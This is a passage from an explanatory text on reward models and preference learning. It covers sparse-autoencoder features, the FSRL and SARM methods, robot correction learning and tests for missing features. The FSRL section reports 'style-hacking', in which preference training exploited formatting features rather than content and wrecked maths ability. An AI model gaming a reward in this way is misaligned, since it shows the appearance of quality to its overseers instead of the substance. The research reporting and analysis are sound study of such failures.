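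On Community Alignment, a reward model with 8 billion parameters predicted 68.7% of choices, and one with 3 billion predicted 68.6%. The score could have levelled off because people's choices are noisy or because both models miss a property that affects those choices, so the comparison doesn't show whether the denominator is too low.

The share can also understate how complete the features are, because the sparse features predict choices only through a weighted sum, while the reward model can combine properties in any way it learns. The prompt is a likely source of such combinations. Both replies answer the same prompt, so a property of the prompt cancels in a weighted sum and can matter only by changing how much the properties of the replies count. When Movva and colleagues added interactions between prompt and reply to the full embeddings, the AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, while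 the average over datasets rose only from 0.717 to 0.726. At least some of the gap on HH-RLHF therefore comes from using a weighted sum, and the features may contain more than 30% of what matters there.

### Properties the features miss

The most important omission is questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. Movva and colleagues removed them because correctness may dominate people's choices on them and text embeddings, and therefore φ, are unlikely to encode it. So the 67% describes only subjective questions. In our reply example, accuracy has the largest weight.

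Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote down why they preferred a reply, so the features can be checked against people's stated reasons instead of another model's score. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether the reason matched any of the four active features, and found a match in 60.4% of cases. The rate was 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features, so the active features do pick up real reasons. But about 40% of the reasons matched none of the active features. Some of those were brief or badly expressed, and others may be about properties that the autoencoder missed.

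A comparison with Inverse Constitutional AI also revealed missing properties. In that method, a language model looks at individual pairs and proposes principles that would explain the choices. Movva and colleagues put the top ten features from each method on five datasets into joint regressions. Of their own 50 features, 34 were significant predictors, but so were 21 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. The autoencoder's top ten had therefore left out some of what predicts people's choices, often broad qualities like creativity and clarity. Inverse Constitutional AI, in turn, failed to find that LMArena users dislike refusals.

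Adding features doesn't seem to improve prediction much. Movva and colleagues tried autoencoders with 16 to 128 features, and the larger ones didn't predict preferences better. On Community Alignment, the largest found 72 distinct properties, compared with 24 for the standard size. People may not care about the additional 48, or those properties may be rare or overlap with the other 24, and we can't tell which from the AUC.

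### The same feature, with opposite weights

Here are some of the properties that Movva and colleagues found, with the change in a reply's chance of winning when it has more of the property than its rival:

| Dataset | Property | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
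| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

LMArena users vote against refusals, while HH-RLHF annotators prefer them when the request is violent or illegal. To check that such conflicts didn't come from differences between the autoencoders, Movva and colleagues had a language model label 10,000 pairs in each dataset for the same set of properties. Flippant jokes helped a reply on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it on HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena, but on PRISM it had the largest negative effect of any property.

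A developer who pools these datasets and fits one weight vector will get a compromise that may suit nobody. But the conflicts don't prove that the people have different values. The datasets also differ in their prompts, replies and instructions, and as we saw, the same values can produce opposite weights on different data. Adding a feature for the source of each pair would let the weights differ between datasets, but the developer still wouldn't know which weights to use for a new user.

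The result for sustainability shows that a single weight can mislead. About 75% of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain the negative weight. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts, so people disliked it as an unrequested digression. A reward model with a fixed negative weight on sustainability would also penalise it in answers to people who had asked about it. The feature is in φ, but its value depends on whether the user wants it, so the assumption that preference is linear in the features fails here.

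Annotators within one dataset also disagree. The most divisive property in Community Alignment was whether a reply used paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Fitting a separate weight for each annotator on this one feature, using up to 16 of their conversations, improved AUC by as much as 1.1%.

### Relabelling the refusals

When a feature captures a preference, a developer can use it to find the comparisons that express that preference. Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 LMArena pairs on which the refusal feature was strongest and swapped the winner and loser in each. In these pairs, one reply typically refused a toxic request and the other often complied.

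They then trained reward models on the data with and without the swaps. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark described earlier, accuracy rose from 8.9% without the swaps to 46.2% with them. Guessing would score 25%. The "+37%" in the paper's abstract is this gain in percentage points. Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark stayed within the margin of error.

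This is good evidence that the feature identifies the comparisons responsible for the unsafe behaviour, but not that the new reward model is closer to what LMArena's users wanted. Those users had voted for the replies that complied, and Movva and colleagues overruled them. That may well be right, but it depends on a judgement about whose preferences should count, which can't come from a better φ.

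The repair was also possible only because φ already contained a refusal feature. The original model gave that feature what the researchers considered the wrong sign. A developer who can't detect a property can't find and relabel the pairs that involve it.

### A reward model built from sparse features

Movva and colleagues use features to describe preference data. SARM, the method in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, uses them to produce the reward itself:

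1. Run about 50 million passages of web text through a Llama 3 language model and record the activations at the middle layer, at the last token of each passage.
2. Train an autoencoder on these activations, with 16 features for every activation. For a model with 4,096 activations, that makes 65,536 features, of which 192 can be active at once.
3. Throw away the layers above the middle one and freeze the encoder.
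4. Give each feature a weight, and train these weights and the lower layers on 80,000 comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss.

The reward is Σ wⱼfⱼ, which is the weighted sum w·φ(X) with the feature activations as φ(X). A feature for ethical considerations received a positive weight, and one for harmful advice received a negative weight. The feature with the largest positive weight among the paper's main examples is for calculations and programming. Two of the three passages shown for it contain a boxed final answer, so it may respond to the look of a worked solution rather than its correctness.

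A SARM model with 4.3 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, above GPT-4.1 at 72.3 and a conventional reward model with 7.5 billion parameters at 71.8. A reward model's score can therefore be linear in sparse features without losing accuracy. However, the two smaller SARM models scored 62.5 and 64.2, below every other model in the comparison.

When the researchers replaced the pretrained encoder with a random one of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. The pretrained features clearly help, but a network without them still did better than some conventional reward models.

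As with other reward models that train their features, these scores don't show that preferences were linear in the features SARM started with. SARM freezes the encoder but trains the layers below it, which can learn to represent new information along the encoder's directions.

The researchers also tested whether they could change one preference at a time. They picked the feature most associated with safe replies and multiplied its weight by a constant. Rewards for the safe replies to safety questions rose, and other rewards hardly changed. This is largely a result of the design, since a feature's weight can't affect a reply on which the feature is inactive. Still, it shows that this feature was active mostly where it should be, though not that it covers every kind of safety.

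### Which features preference training changes

Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), the method in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, trains a language model to write preferred replies rather than to score replies. It restricts the training to changes that we can read as features.

The method trains a small adapter at one layer while the language model and its autoencoder stay frozen. The adapter takes the activation vector as input and outputs a number for each feature. A positive number strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. The autoencoder's decoder turns these numbers into a correction, which the method adds to the activations. Training adjusts the adapter to make the model more likely to write the preferred reply in each pair than the rejected one, with a penalty for changing many features.

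The researchers applied FSRL to two Gemma 2 models using the UltraFeedback dataset. They then had a language model sort the features into groups, including *alignment* features (ideas like ethics, safety and honesty) and *style* features (formatting, lists and punctuation).

| | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment features, share of active features | 23% → 13% | 19% → 9% |
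| Style features, share of active features | 19% → 50% | 12% → 42% |
| Preference loss before training | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Loss with the trained adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Loss without its changes to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Loss without its changes to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Loss without either | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Most of the improvement that depends on these two groups came from style. The researchers call this style-hacking, because the adapter satisfies the preference data through presentation instead of content. But the larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval, where another language model compares replies, fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its score on school mathematics fell from 76% to zero. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same objective left the mathematics score at 78%, so the preference data alone doesn't explain the drop. The researchers suspect that the adapter pushed style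 features to extreme values because nothing penalised it for moving away from the original model.

These results don't show that people care more about style than about honesty, because the preference labels in this version of UltraFeedback came from an automated reward model. LMArena users show some of the same taste, favouring headings and lists, but that doesn't show how style compares with honesty. The language model that sorted the features also agreed only moderately with human labels.

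A second experiment shows that the larger model could fit the data without style features. With those features blocked from the start, a newly trained adapter relied on other features and reached a loss of 2.62, lower than the 2.74 of a fully fine-tuned model. The features that one training run changes are therefore a poor guide to those the preferences depend on.

Turning off both groups of features raised the loss by more than the sum of the two separate increases. For the larger model, the loss rose by 1.64 rather than 0.96. The researchers take this as a sign that the model's representations of style and alignment are entangled. They may be, but the result is weak evidence against linearity, because the loss is curved and a purely additive score can produce the same pattern. Suppose two groups of features each add 2 to the preferred reply's lead. With the Bradley–Terry loss, removing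 one group raises the loss by 0.11, and removing both raises it by 0.68 rather than 0.22.

### What a sparse autoencoder loses

An autoencoder trains without preference labels, so its reconstruction can leave out properties that people care about. The effect of these omissions depends on how a method uses the features. FSRL adds its correction to the original activations, so the language model keeps whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, although the feature analysis doesn't cover that information. SARM computes its reward from the features alone, so it loses anything the encoder misses unless the lower layers learn to express it another way.

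Sparse features lose some of the information about human preferences in the embeddings that the autoencoder takes as input. In experiments by Movva and colleagues, the sparse features kept 84% of the improvement over guessing that a linear classifier achieved on the embeddings themselves. Both models are linear, so the missing 16% reflects information that a linear model can use in the embeddings but not in the sparse features.

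Autoencoders can also split one property into several features. Movva and colleagues found that a standard autoencoder, whose activations can't be negative, tends to learn two features for one property, one for when the first reply has more of it and one for when the second does. They allowed negative activations to avoid this, but larger autoencoders still produced more redundant features.

Splitting a feature into narrower ones loses no information by itself, but it can cause a selection method to discard features that matter. Suppose 4% of replies leak private details, and a single feature for leaks has a weight of −1. After rescaling by the standard deviation, its weight is about −0.2. If the autoencoder instead has separate features for medical, financial, family and workplace leaks, each active in 1% of replies, each has a rescaled weight of about −0.1. A lasso that shrinks weights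 toward zero by 0.15 would keep the single feature but discard all four narrower ones.

The opposite problem is a feature that mixes several properties. *The Anatomy of Alignment* reports that style features in the smaller Gemma model were also involved in other computations, and that training without them lowered the mathematics score from 7% to 2%. A developer who removed such a feature, thinking it affected only formatting, would also disrupt those other computations.

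### Does pretraining already supply the features?

The optimistic view is that a language model learns nearly everything people care about from pretraining on human text, so preference data only has to set the weights on the learned features, φ. If so, a developer could freeze φ without worrying much about whether it is complete. The commenters in the bottleneck debate who pointed to a single direction for good behaviour had a similar view.

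Two experiments support the idea that learned features capture much of human preference. Movva and colleagues trained their autoencoders without preference labels, yet the features recovered two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. FSRL fitted its preference data about as well as full fine-tuning did, without changing the language model or the autoencoder's features. The FSRL experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, however, because its language models had already had instruction training.

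A sceptic could object that these results concern only properties that are common in the data and easy to read from text. Fine-tuning still gave better predictions of choices than frozen embeddings did, and the test did not cover correctness. *The Anatomy of Alignment* also cites evidence that models trained for reasoning develop new features, which an autoencoder trained on an earlier model may not capture. FSRL can't discover these features because it uses a fixed set.

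The two readings predict different results as preference data grows. Researchers could test this by starting with a language model that has had no preference training and using the same comparisons to train three reward models: a weighted sum of its frozen activations, a nonlinear network on those activations, and a fully fine-tuned model. They could then test the reward models on pairs of responses that differ in a known property, such as privacy, using labels from people who have checked for that property.

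| Result with plenty of data | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The weighted sum does as well as fine-tuning | Pretraining supplied the feature in a linear form |
| Only the nonlinear network catches up with fine-tuning | The feature is present, but the preference isn't linear in the activations |
| Fine-tuning stays ahead of both | The frozen activations lack the feature, or contain it in a form that is too hard to learn |
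| All three do badly | The models can't detect the property, or the training comparisons don't reveal its weight |

The optimistic reading predicts the first result for nearly every property people care about, including rare ones. The sceptical reading predicts that fine-tuning will keep its lead on some properties, however many comparisons the developer collects. Movva and colleagues' comparison of embeddings with a fine-tuned reward model comes closest to this test, but the embeddings and the reward model came from different language models, and the score was an average over whatever properties happened to vary in the data.

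## Detecting and repairing an incomplete representation

A woman pushes away a robot arm because it is carrying a cup too close to her. The robot has a feature for the arm's height above the table but none for its distance from people. Her push also happens to lower the arm a little. The robot registers only the change in height, so it infers that she wants the cup lower and carries it closer to the table from then on.

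This is omitted-variable bias after a single piece of feedback. Tracking uncertainty about the weights wouldn't prevent it, because a probability distribution over w assigns probability only to possible weights, and here none of them are right. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) gave the robot a way to check whether any of its features explains the push.

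### How much to learn from a push

Normally, the robot compares the path it had planned with the path the push produced, and moves its weights in the direction of the difference:

new w = w + α·(φ(corrected path) − φ(planned path)),

where α sets the size of the step. The modified method assumes that people don't waste effort. If a much weaker push would have changed the known features in the same way, the person was probably trying to change something else. It works as follows:

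1. Record the push u and compute the features of the path it produces.
2. Find the weakest push u* that would have produced the same feature values.
3. Compute β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)), where k is how many numbers describe a push.
4. Convert β̂ into a probability that the push concerned a known feature, using earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew.
5. Update the weights in the usual direction, but scale the step by a factor that falls to zero when the push is certainly about something else.

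Suppose three numbers describe a push, one for the force in each direction. The woman pushes the arm sideways with a force of 3 and accidentally downwards with a force of 1. A downward push of 1 alone would have caused the same change in height, so β̂ = 3 / (2(10 − 1)), or about 0.17. Someone who wanted the cup lower might push down with a force of 1 and sideways with only 0.2, in which case β̂ is 37.5 and the robot should learn from the push.

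To test the estimate, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a real robot arm once to correct its distance from the table, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. They then ran the algorithm on the recordings with different features removed. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person was correcting. Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still noticeably changed the values of the known ones, so the robot would have learned something false from them under the normal update.

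In a user study with 12 participants, the robot arm either carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. The scaled update brought the arm significantly closer to the desired behaviour than the normal update when the relevant feature was missing, and did equally well when it was present. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the scaled update, but they didn't rate the robot significantly higher on completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, since a robot that ignores a push its features can't explain still doesn't do what the person asked.

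The estimate can be wrong in both directions. A clumsy push towards the table wastes effort, so it looks as if it is about something else. A person might also push the arm straight down because it is blocking her view. Since that is the most efficient way to change the arm's height, the robot would confidently and wrongly conclude that she cares about height.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the approach to full demonstrations of a task. They warn that a robot may explain a person's input fairly well with the features it has and treat the rest as noise. A more expressive model makes this more likely, because it has more ways to fit each input. Each input may then fit some set of weights even though no single set fits them all, so only a lot of varied input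 can reveal the problem.

Without such a check, more feedback can make a learner perform worse. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) simulated 500 people whose preferences were a weighted sum of three features. Each gave one demonstration and then answered ten questions about which of two movements was better. The standard method learned well when it had all three features, but when one was missing, its performance got worse as people answered more questions, because it treated every answer as information about the two features it had.

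### Asking about options with equal features

A more direct test for a missing feature is to show people pairs of options with the same feature values and see whether they still prefer one. Replies C and D from the earlier example are equally accurate and equally long, but only D protects the colleague. If 73 of 100 users choose D, something besides accuracy and length matters to them, because a split that uneven would almost never happen if they were indifferent.

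With many different pairs, the developer doesn't know in advance which option a missing feature would favour. One solution is to ask each person about the same pair twice, with the order swapped and some time in between. Someone who is indifferent will repeat their choice 50% of the time, while someone who picks D with probability 0.73 will repeat it 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). With 200 such pairs, 61% is about three standard errors above 50%.

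This works only if most of the pairs differ in the missing feature. If one pair in ten does, the rate of agreement is 51%, which is too close to chance to detect with 200 pairs. Constructing pairs is therefore better than drawing them at random. A developer could ask a language model to write two replies that match on every feature in φ and differ as much as possible otherwise.

Exact matches are hard to find if φ has 4,096 activations, because two different replies usually have different vectors. The test is more practical after projection, when the replies only have to match on about ten dimensions, so it is a natural way to check whether projection has discarded something important.

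Options used to test for a missing feature have to match on their features, not just on their predicted scores. With weights of 2 for accuracy and 1 for privacy, an accurate reply that exposes a colleague gets the same predicted score as a half-accurate one that protects him. If people consistently prefer one of them, the weights may be wrong, or the value may not be a weighted sum.

### Missing feature, noise, non-linearity or disagreement?

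The errors of a fitted model are another place to look. For each comparison, the error is the recorded choice (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. Checking whether these errors vary with accuracy or length won't reveal that privacy is missing, because fitting the weights makes the errors uncorrelated with every feature in the model. The developer has to compare them with something the model leaves out:

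- If the errors vary with the product of two features or the square of one, the value is probably not linear in φ.
- If they vary with who made the choice, people probably weight the features differently.
- If they vary with a new property, such as whether a reply names anyone, that property may belong in φ.

The last check requires someone to think of the property first. Reading the pairs on which the model was most confidently wrong can help, as can asking a language model what the preferred replies have in common.

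None of these patterns is conclusive by itself. Suppose the features omit privacy, and only very long replies tend to breach it. The errors will then vary with the square of length, and a neural network will predict choices better than a weighted sum does, even if the true value is linear in accuracy and privacy. Pairs with equal features can distinguish a missing feature from non-linearity, because non-linearity can't make anyone prefer one of two options that φ describes identically.

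Each explanation, taken alone, predicts a different set of results:

| Explanation | Same person, same pair again | Pairs with equal features | What improves prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Answers often change | No consistent preference | Nothing, beyond a certain point |
| Non-linearity | Answers mostly repeat | No consistent preference | A flexible model of the same features |
| Disagreement about weights | Answers mostly repeat, but differ between people | No consistent preference | Separate weights for each person |
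| Missing feature | Answers mostly repeat | Some people consistently prefer one | A new feature |

The most obvious explanation for a preference model's errors is noise in people's choices, and it is one of the easiest to test. If people repeat their own choices 90% of the time and a model predicts only 70% of them, noise doesn't account for most of the model's errors. Most preference datasets don't allow this check because they contain only one judgement of each pair.

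The developer should analyse the pairs with equal features separately for each person, because opposite tastes can cancel out in pooled data, as we saw with users who like long replies and users who like short ones.

These tests can only detect what people notice, so they would miss a code vulnerability that evaluators overlook.

### Teaching the missing feature

When a robot has signs that a feature is missing, it can ask the person to teach it that feature. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues let people do this by moving the robot's arm in what they call a feature trace. To teach the robot about closeness to a laptop, the person places the arm directly above the laptop and gradually moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance.

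The method assumes that a trace starts where the feature is at its highest and that the value never rises along the way. A trace of 50 positions therefore orders 1,225 pairs, which gives the robot a lot of information for little effort. Having people rate each position with a number would take far more work, and people are unreliable at it. The robot trains a neural network on its raw state to reproduce these orderings, adds the network's output to φ as a new feature, and then learns its weight from corrections or demonstrations.

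In experiments on a physical robot arm, the learned features closely resembled the true ones. When one feature was missing, teaching it separately produced a reward that generalised better than one a neural network learned directly from the raw state and the known features. Non-experts also taught useful features in an online simulation. When people taught every feature from scratch, the method usually did better than the neural network, though the advantage was less clear when novices taught the features.

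Mehta and Losey got less favourable results when they compared feature teaching with their own neural network, which learns from the raw state by scoring the person's input above slightly altered versions of it. Ten simulated people taught a real robot arm to move close to a table, avoid a laptop or keep a cup upright. For each missing feature, they gave ten feature demonstrations, followed by one demonstration of the task and 19 corrections. The neural network received the same task demonstration and corrections, but no feature demonstrations.

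The neural network found a better path than feature teaching in all three tasks when one feature was missing, but did worse in two of them when none were. So a fixed list of features helps when it is complete and can hurt when it isn't. Both teams were testing their own methods. Mehta and Losey's tasks also each depended on only two simple properties that the robot's state already contained, so it is hard to tell how well learning from the raw state would work when dozens of properties matter.

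Feature teaching also depends on the person knowing what is missing and being able to demonstrate it. Moving a robot arm away from a laptop is easy, but demonstrating "slow down near fragile objects" is harder. For a chat assistant, the equivalent might be a series of replies ordered from most to least discreet. To write that series, the person must first identify privacy as the missing feature, which is often harder than writing the replies.

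### Learning how the person sees the options

Another approach doesn't require anyone to name the feature. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, try to learn the representation that the person uses. Their method, RAPL, starts with a pretrained vision network and adjusts it with rankings of robot videos:

1. Show the person three videos, i, j and k, and ask for a ranking from best to worst.
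2. Treat the ranking as a judgement that i is more similar to j than to k in the ways that matter to the person.
3. Adjust φ so that the distances between the videos agree with these judgements.
4. Score a new movement by how closely it matches a video of the task done well.

If d(i, j) is the distance between two videos according to φ, the model for step 3 is

Pr(i is closer to j than to k) = e^(−d(i, j)) / (e^(−d(i, j)) + e^(−d(i, k))).

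This is a Bradley–Terry model with negative distances in place of values. To compute the distance between two videos, the method matches their frames so that the total difference between matched frames is as small as possible. It uses all of the person's feedback to learn φ and computes the reward from the distances, so there is no weight vector to fit.

In one simulated task, the user wanted a robot arm to push two objects to a target together instead of one at a time. With 150 rankings, RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as a robot trained on the true reward. An ordinary reward model trained on the same rankings succeeded at most about 10% of the time, as did the reward based on distances in the pretrained networks. With 25 rankings, RAPL succeeded about 45% of the time.

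These results are impressive, but a computer program produced the rankings from a known reward. Even with these rankings, RAPL's reward for this task had a rank correlation of only 0.59 with the true reward. A robot can therefore do a task well with a reward that is far from perfect, so its success doesn't show that φ has captured everything the user wanted.

*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested RAPL with real rankings and a physical robot arm. The user wanted the robot to pick up a cup by its handle, hold a bag of crisps by the edge, and place a fork gently in a bowl without touching the tines. RAPL learned from 20 rankings per task, then labelled 200 more itself to train the robot's policy. The table gives the share of 15 trials in which the user approved of what the robot did.

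| | Cup | Fork | Bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary reward model, 20 rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary reward model, 60 rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| RAPL, 20 rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 rankings labelled by hand | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

RAPL clearly improved on the original policy in the first task and probably did in the other two. With only 15 trials, a difference of 0.1 is just one or two of them, so we can't tell from the table whether RAPL matches training on 100 hand-labelled rankings. Tian and colleagues took about a day to collect 200 rankings for a single task, so it is a real benefit that RAPL needs only 20.

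RAPL can repair φ only within limits. In the simulations, it trained only the last linear layer of the vision network, which outputs 32 numbers, and kept the rest frozen. In effect, it learned a better projection of the features the network already had. If the frozen layers had discarded the difference between a full cup and an empty one, no ranking could have recovered it.

The videos also limit what the method can learn. If none of them shows the robot near a person, the rankings contain no information about how close is too close. The result is 32 unnamed numbers, so a developer can't tell from them which property was missing before or which are still missing.

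### Aiming questions at uncertain features

Sometimes φ contains the right feature, but its weight is hard to infer from the data. A person teaching a robot to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and move it past a laptop at a different distance each time. Perhaps she doesn't care about the laptop, or she couldn't attend to everything at once.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature j an attention level βⱼ, and assume that people produce a demonstration X with a probability proportional to

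exp(Σ βⱼwⱼφⱼ(X)).

Only the product βⱼwⱼ affects the demonstrations. It is zero if the person doesn't care about the laptop (wⱼ = 0) or if she cares but wasn't paying attention (βⱼ = 0), so demonstrations alone can't distinguish these cases. The method flags features that vary about as much across demonstrations as they would if the demonstrator had ignored them. The person then learns which features are uncertain and is asked for new demonstrations.

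That puts the work back on someone who has already struggled to demonstrate the task. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, later replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons:

1. Divide the candidate features into those that the demonstrations taught well, those they left uncertain, and those that a language model judges irrelevant to the task.
2. Keep what the demonstrations showed about the first group's weights, discard what they seemed to show about the second group's, and assume that the third group's are close to zero.
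3. Choose the pair of movements whose comparison should reduce the remaining uncertainty the most. These pairs differ mainly in the uncertain features.
4. Optionally, tell the person which features to focus on.

In simulations, the new starting point in step 2 led to a better result than standard active learning, which takes all the demonstrations at face value. The advantage was 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The "up to 30.8%" in the abstract is the largest gap, which occurred after four questions in one of the 20 set-ups.

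In a study with 12 people who each answered 20 questions in every condition, both parts of the method, the corrected starting point and the explanations, also significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together than separately. However, the researchers told participants which four objectives to pursue and gave the robot the correct grouping of features. The study is therefore good evidence that the questions work when the diagnosis is right, but not that the robot can make the diagnosis from real people's demonstrations.

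Directing people's attention also has a drawback. In simulations with one uncertain feature, the explanations helped at first, but performance later declined. Answers based only on distance to the laptop don't show how much that distance matters compared with keeping the cup upright. One participant in the study was also unsure how to prioritise the named feature over the others.

Mistakes in the grouping can also be hard to undo. When the robot tells people to focus on the uncertain features, it treats their answers as depending only on those features. So if the language model has wrongly labeled a feature irrelevant, the answers give the robot no direct evidence about that feature's weight.

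The method's biggest limitation is that it can only learn weights for a given set of candidate features, and can't discover a feature outside that set. If two movements have equal features, the model predicts a 50% chance for each answer whatever the weights are, so the answer can't reduce uncertainty about the weights. The question therefore has an expected information gain of zero, and the method never selects it, even though such questions can show that φ is incomplete. To check its feature list, a robot would have to set aside some questions for pairs that are uninformative under its model.

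### Can a test certify completeness?

Learned features do not, in general, capture everything that matters to human preferences. A single pair with equal features can refute completeness if people prefer one item to the other, but no number of ties can prove it. The definition of alignment behind RAPL has the same problem. It counts two representations as fully aligned only if they agree about every possible set of three videos. There are infinitely many such sets, so Tian and colleagues use a sample.

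A sample can support a weaker claim, about how often the representation fails. Suppose a developer randomly draws 300 pairs with equal features, asks enough people about each pair to detect any preference, and finds none. She can then be 95% confident that people have a preference in fewer than about 1% of such pairs. If it takes 50 answers to be reasonably sure about each pair, she needs 15,000 answers.

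A failure that occurs in fewer than 1% of replies may still matter, and a small sample can miss it. If one reply in 1,000 leaks private details, about one pair in 500 has one reply that leaks and one that doesn't, and a sample of 300 pairs has a 55% chance of containing no such pair. The developer would need about 1,500 pairs to have a 95% chance of including one. Deliberately constructed pairs are more likely to expose a leak, but they can't be used to estimate how often leaks occur in ordinary use.

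A developer who controls what the options are can be certain that a representation describes them completely. If a thermostat's only settings are temperature and fan speed, those two numbers fully describe every option, so no test is needed. People's preferences may still depend on the weather or the time of day, which φ would then have to include. If there are only a handful of options, people can compare all of them. A language model's replies, by contrast, can vary in ways that nobody has listed.

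Any estimate from a sample also applies only to options like those in the sample. A search for high scores produces different options, as we saw with the features that an optimiser gives up. So the developer should repeat the test on the options the search finds, preferably before anyone acts on them.
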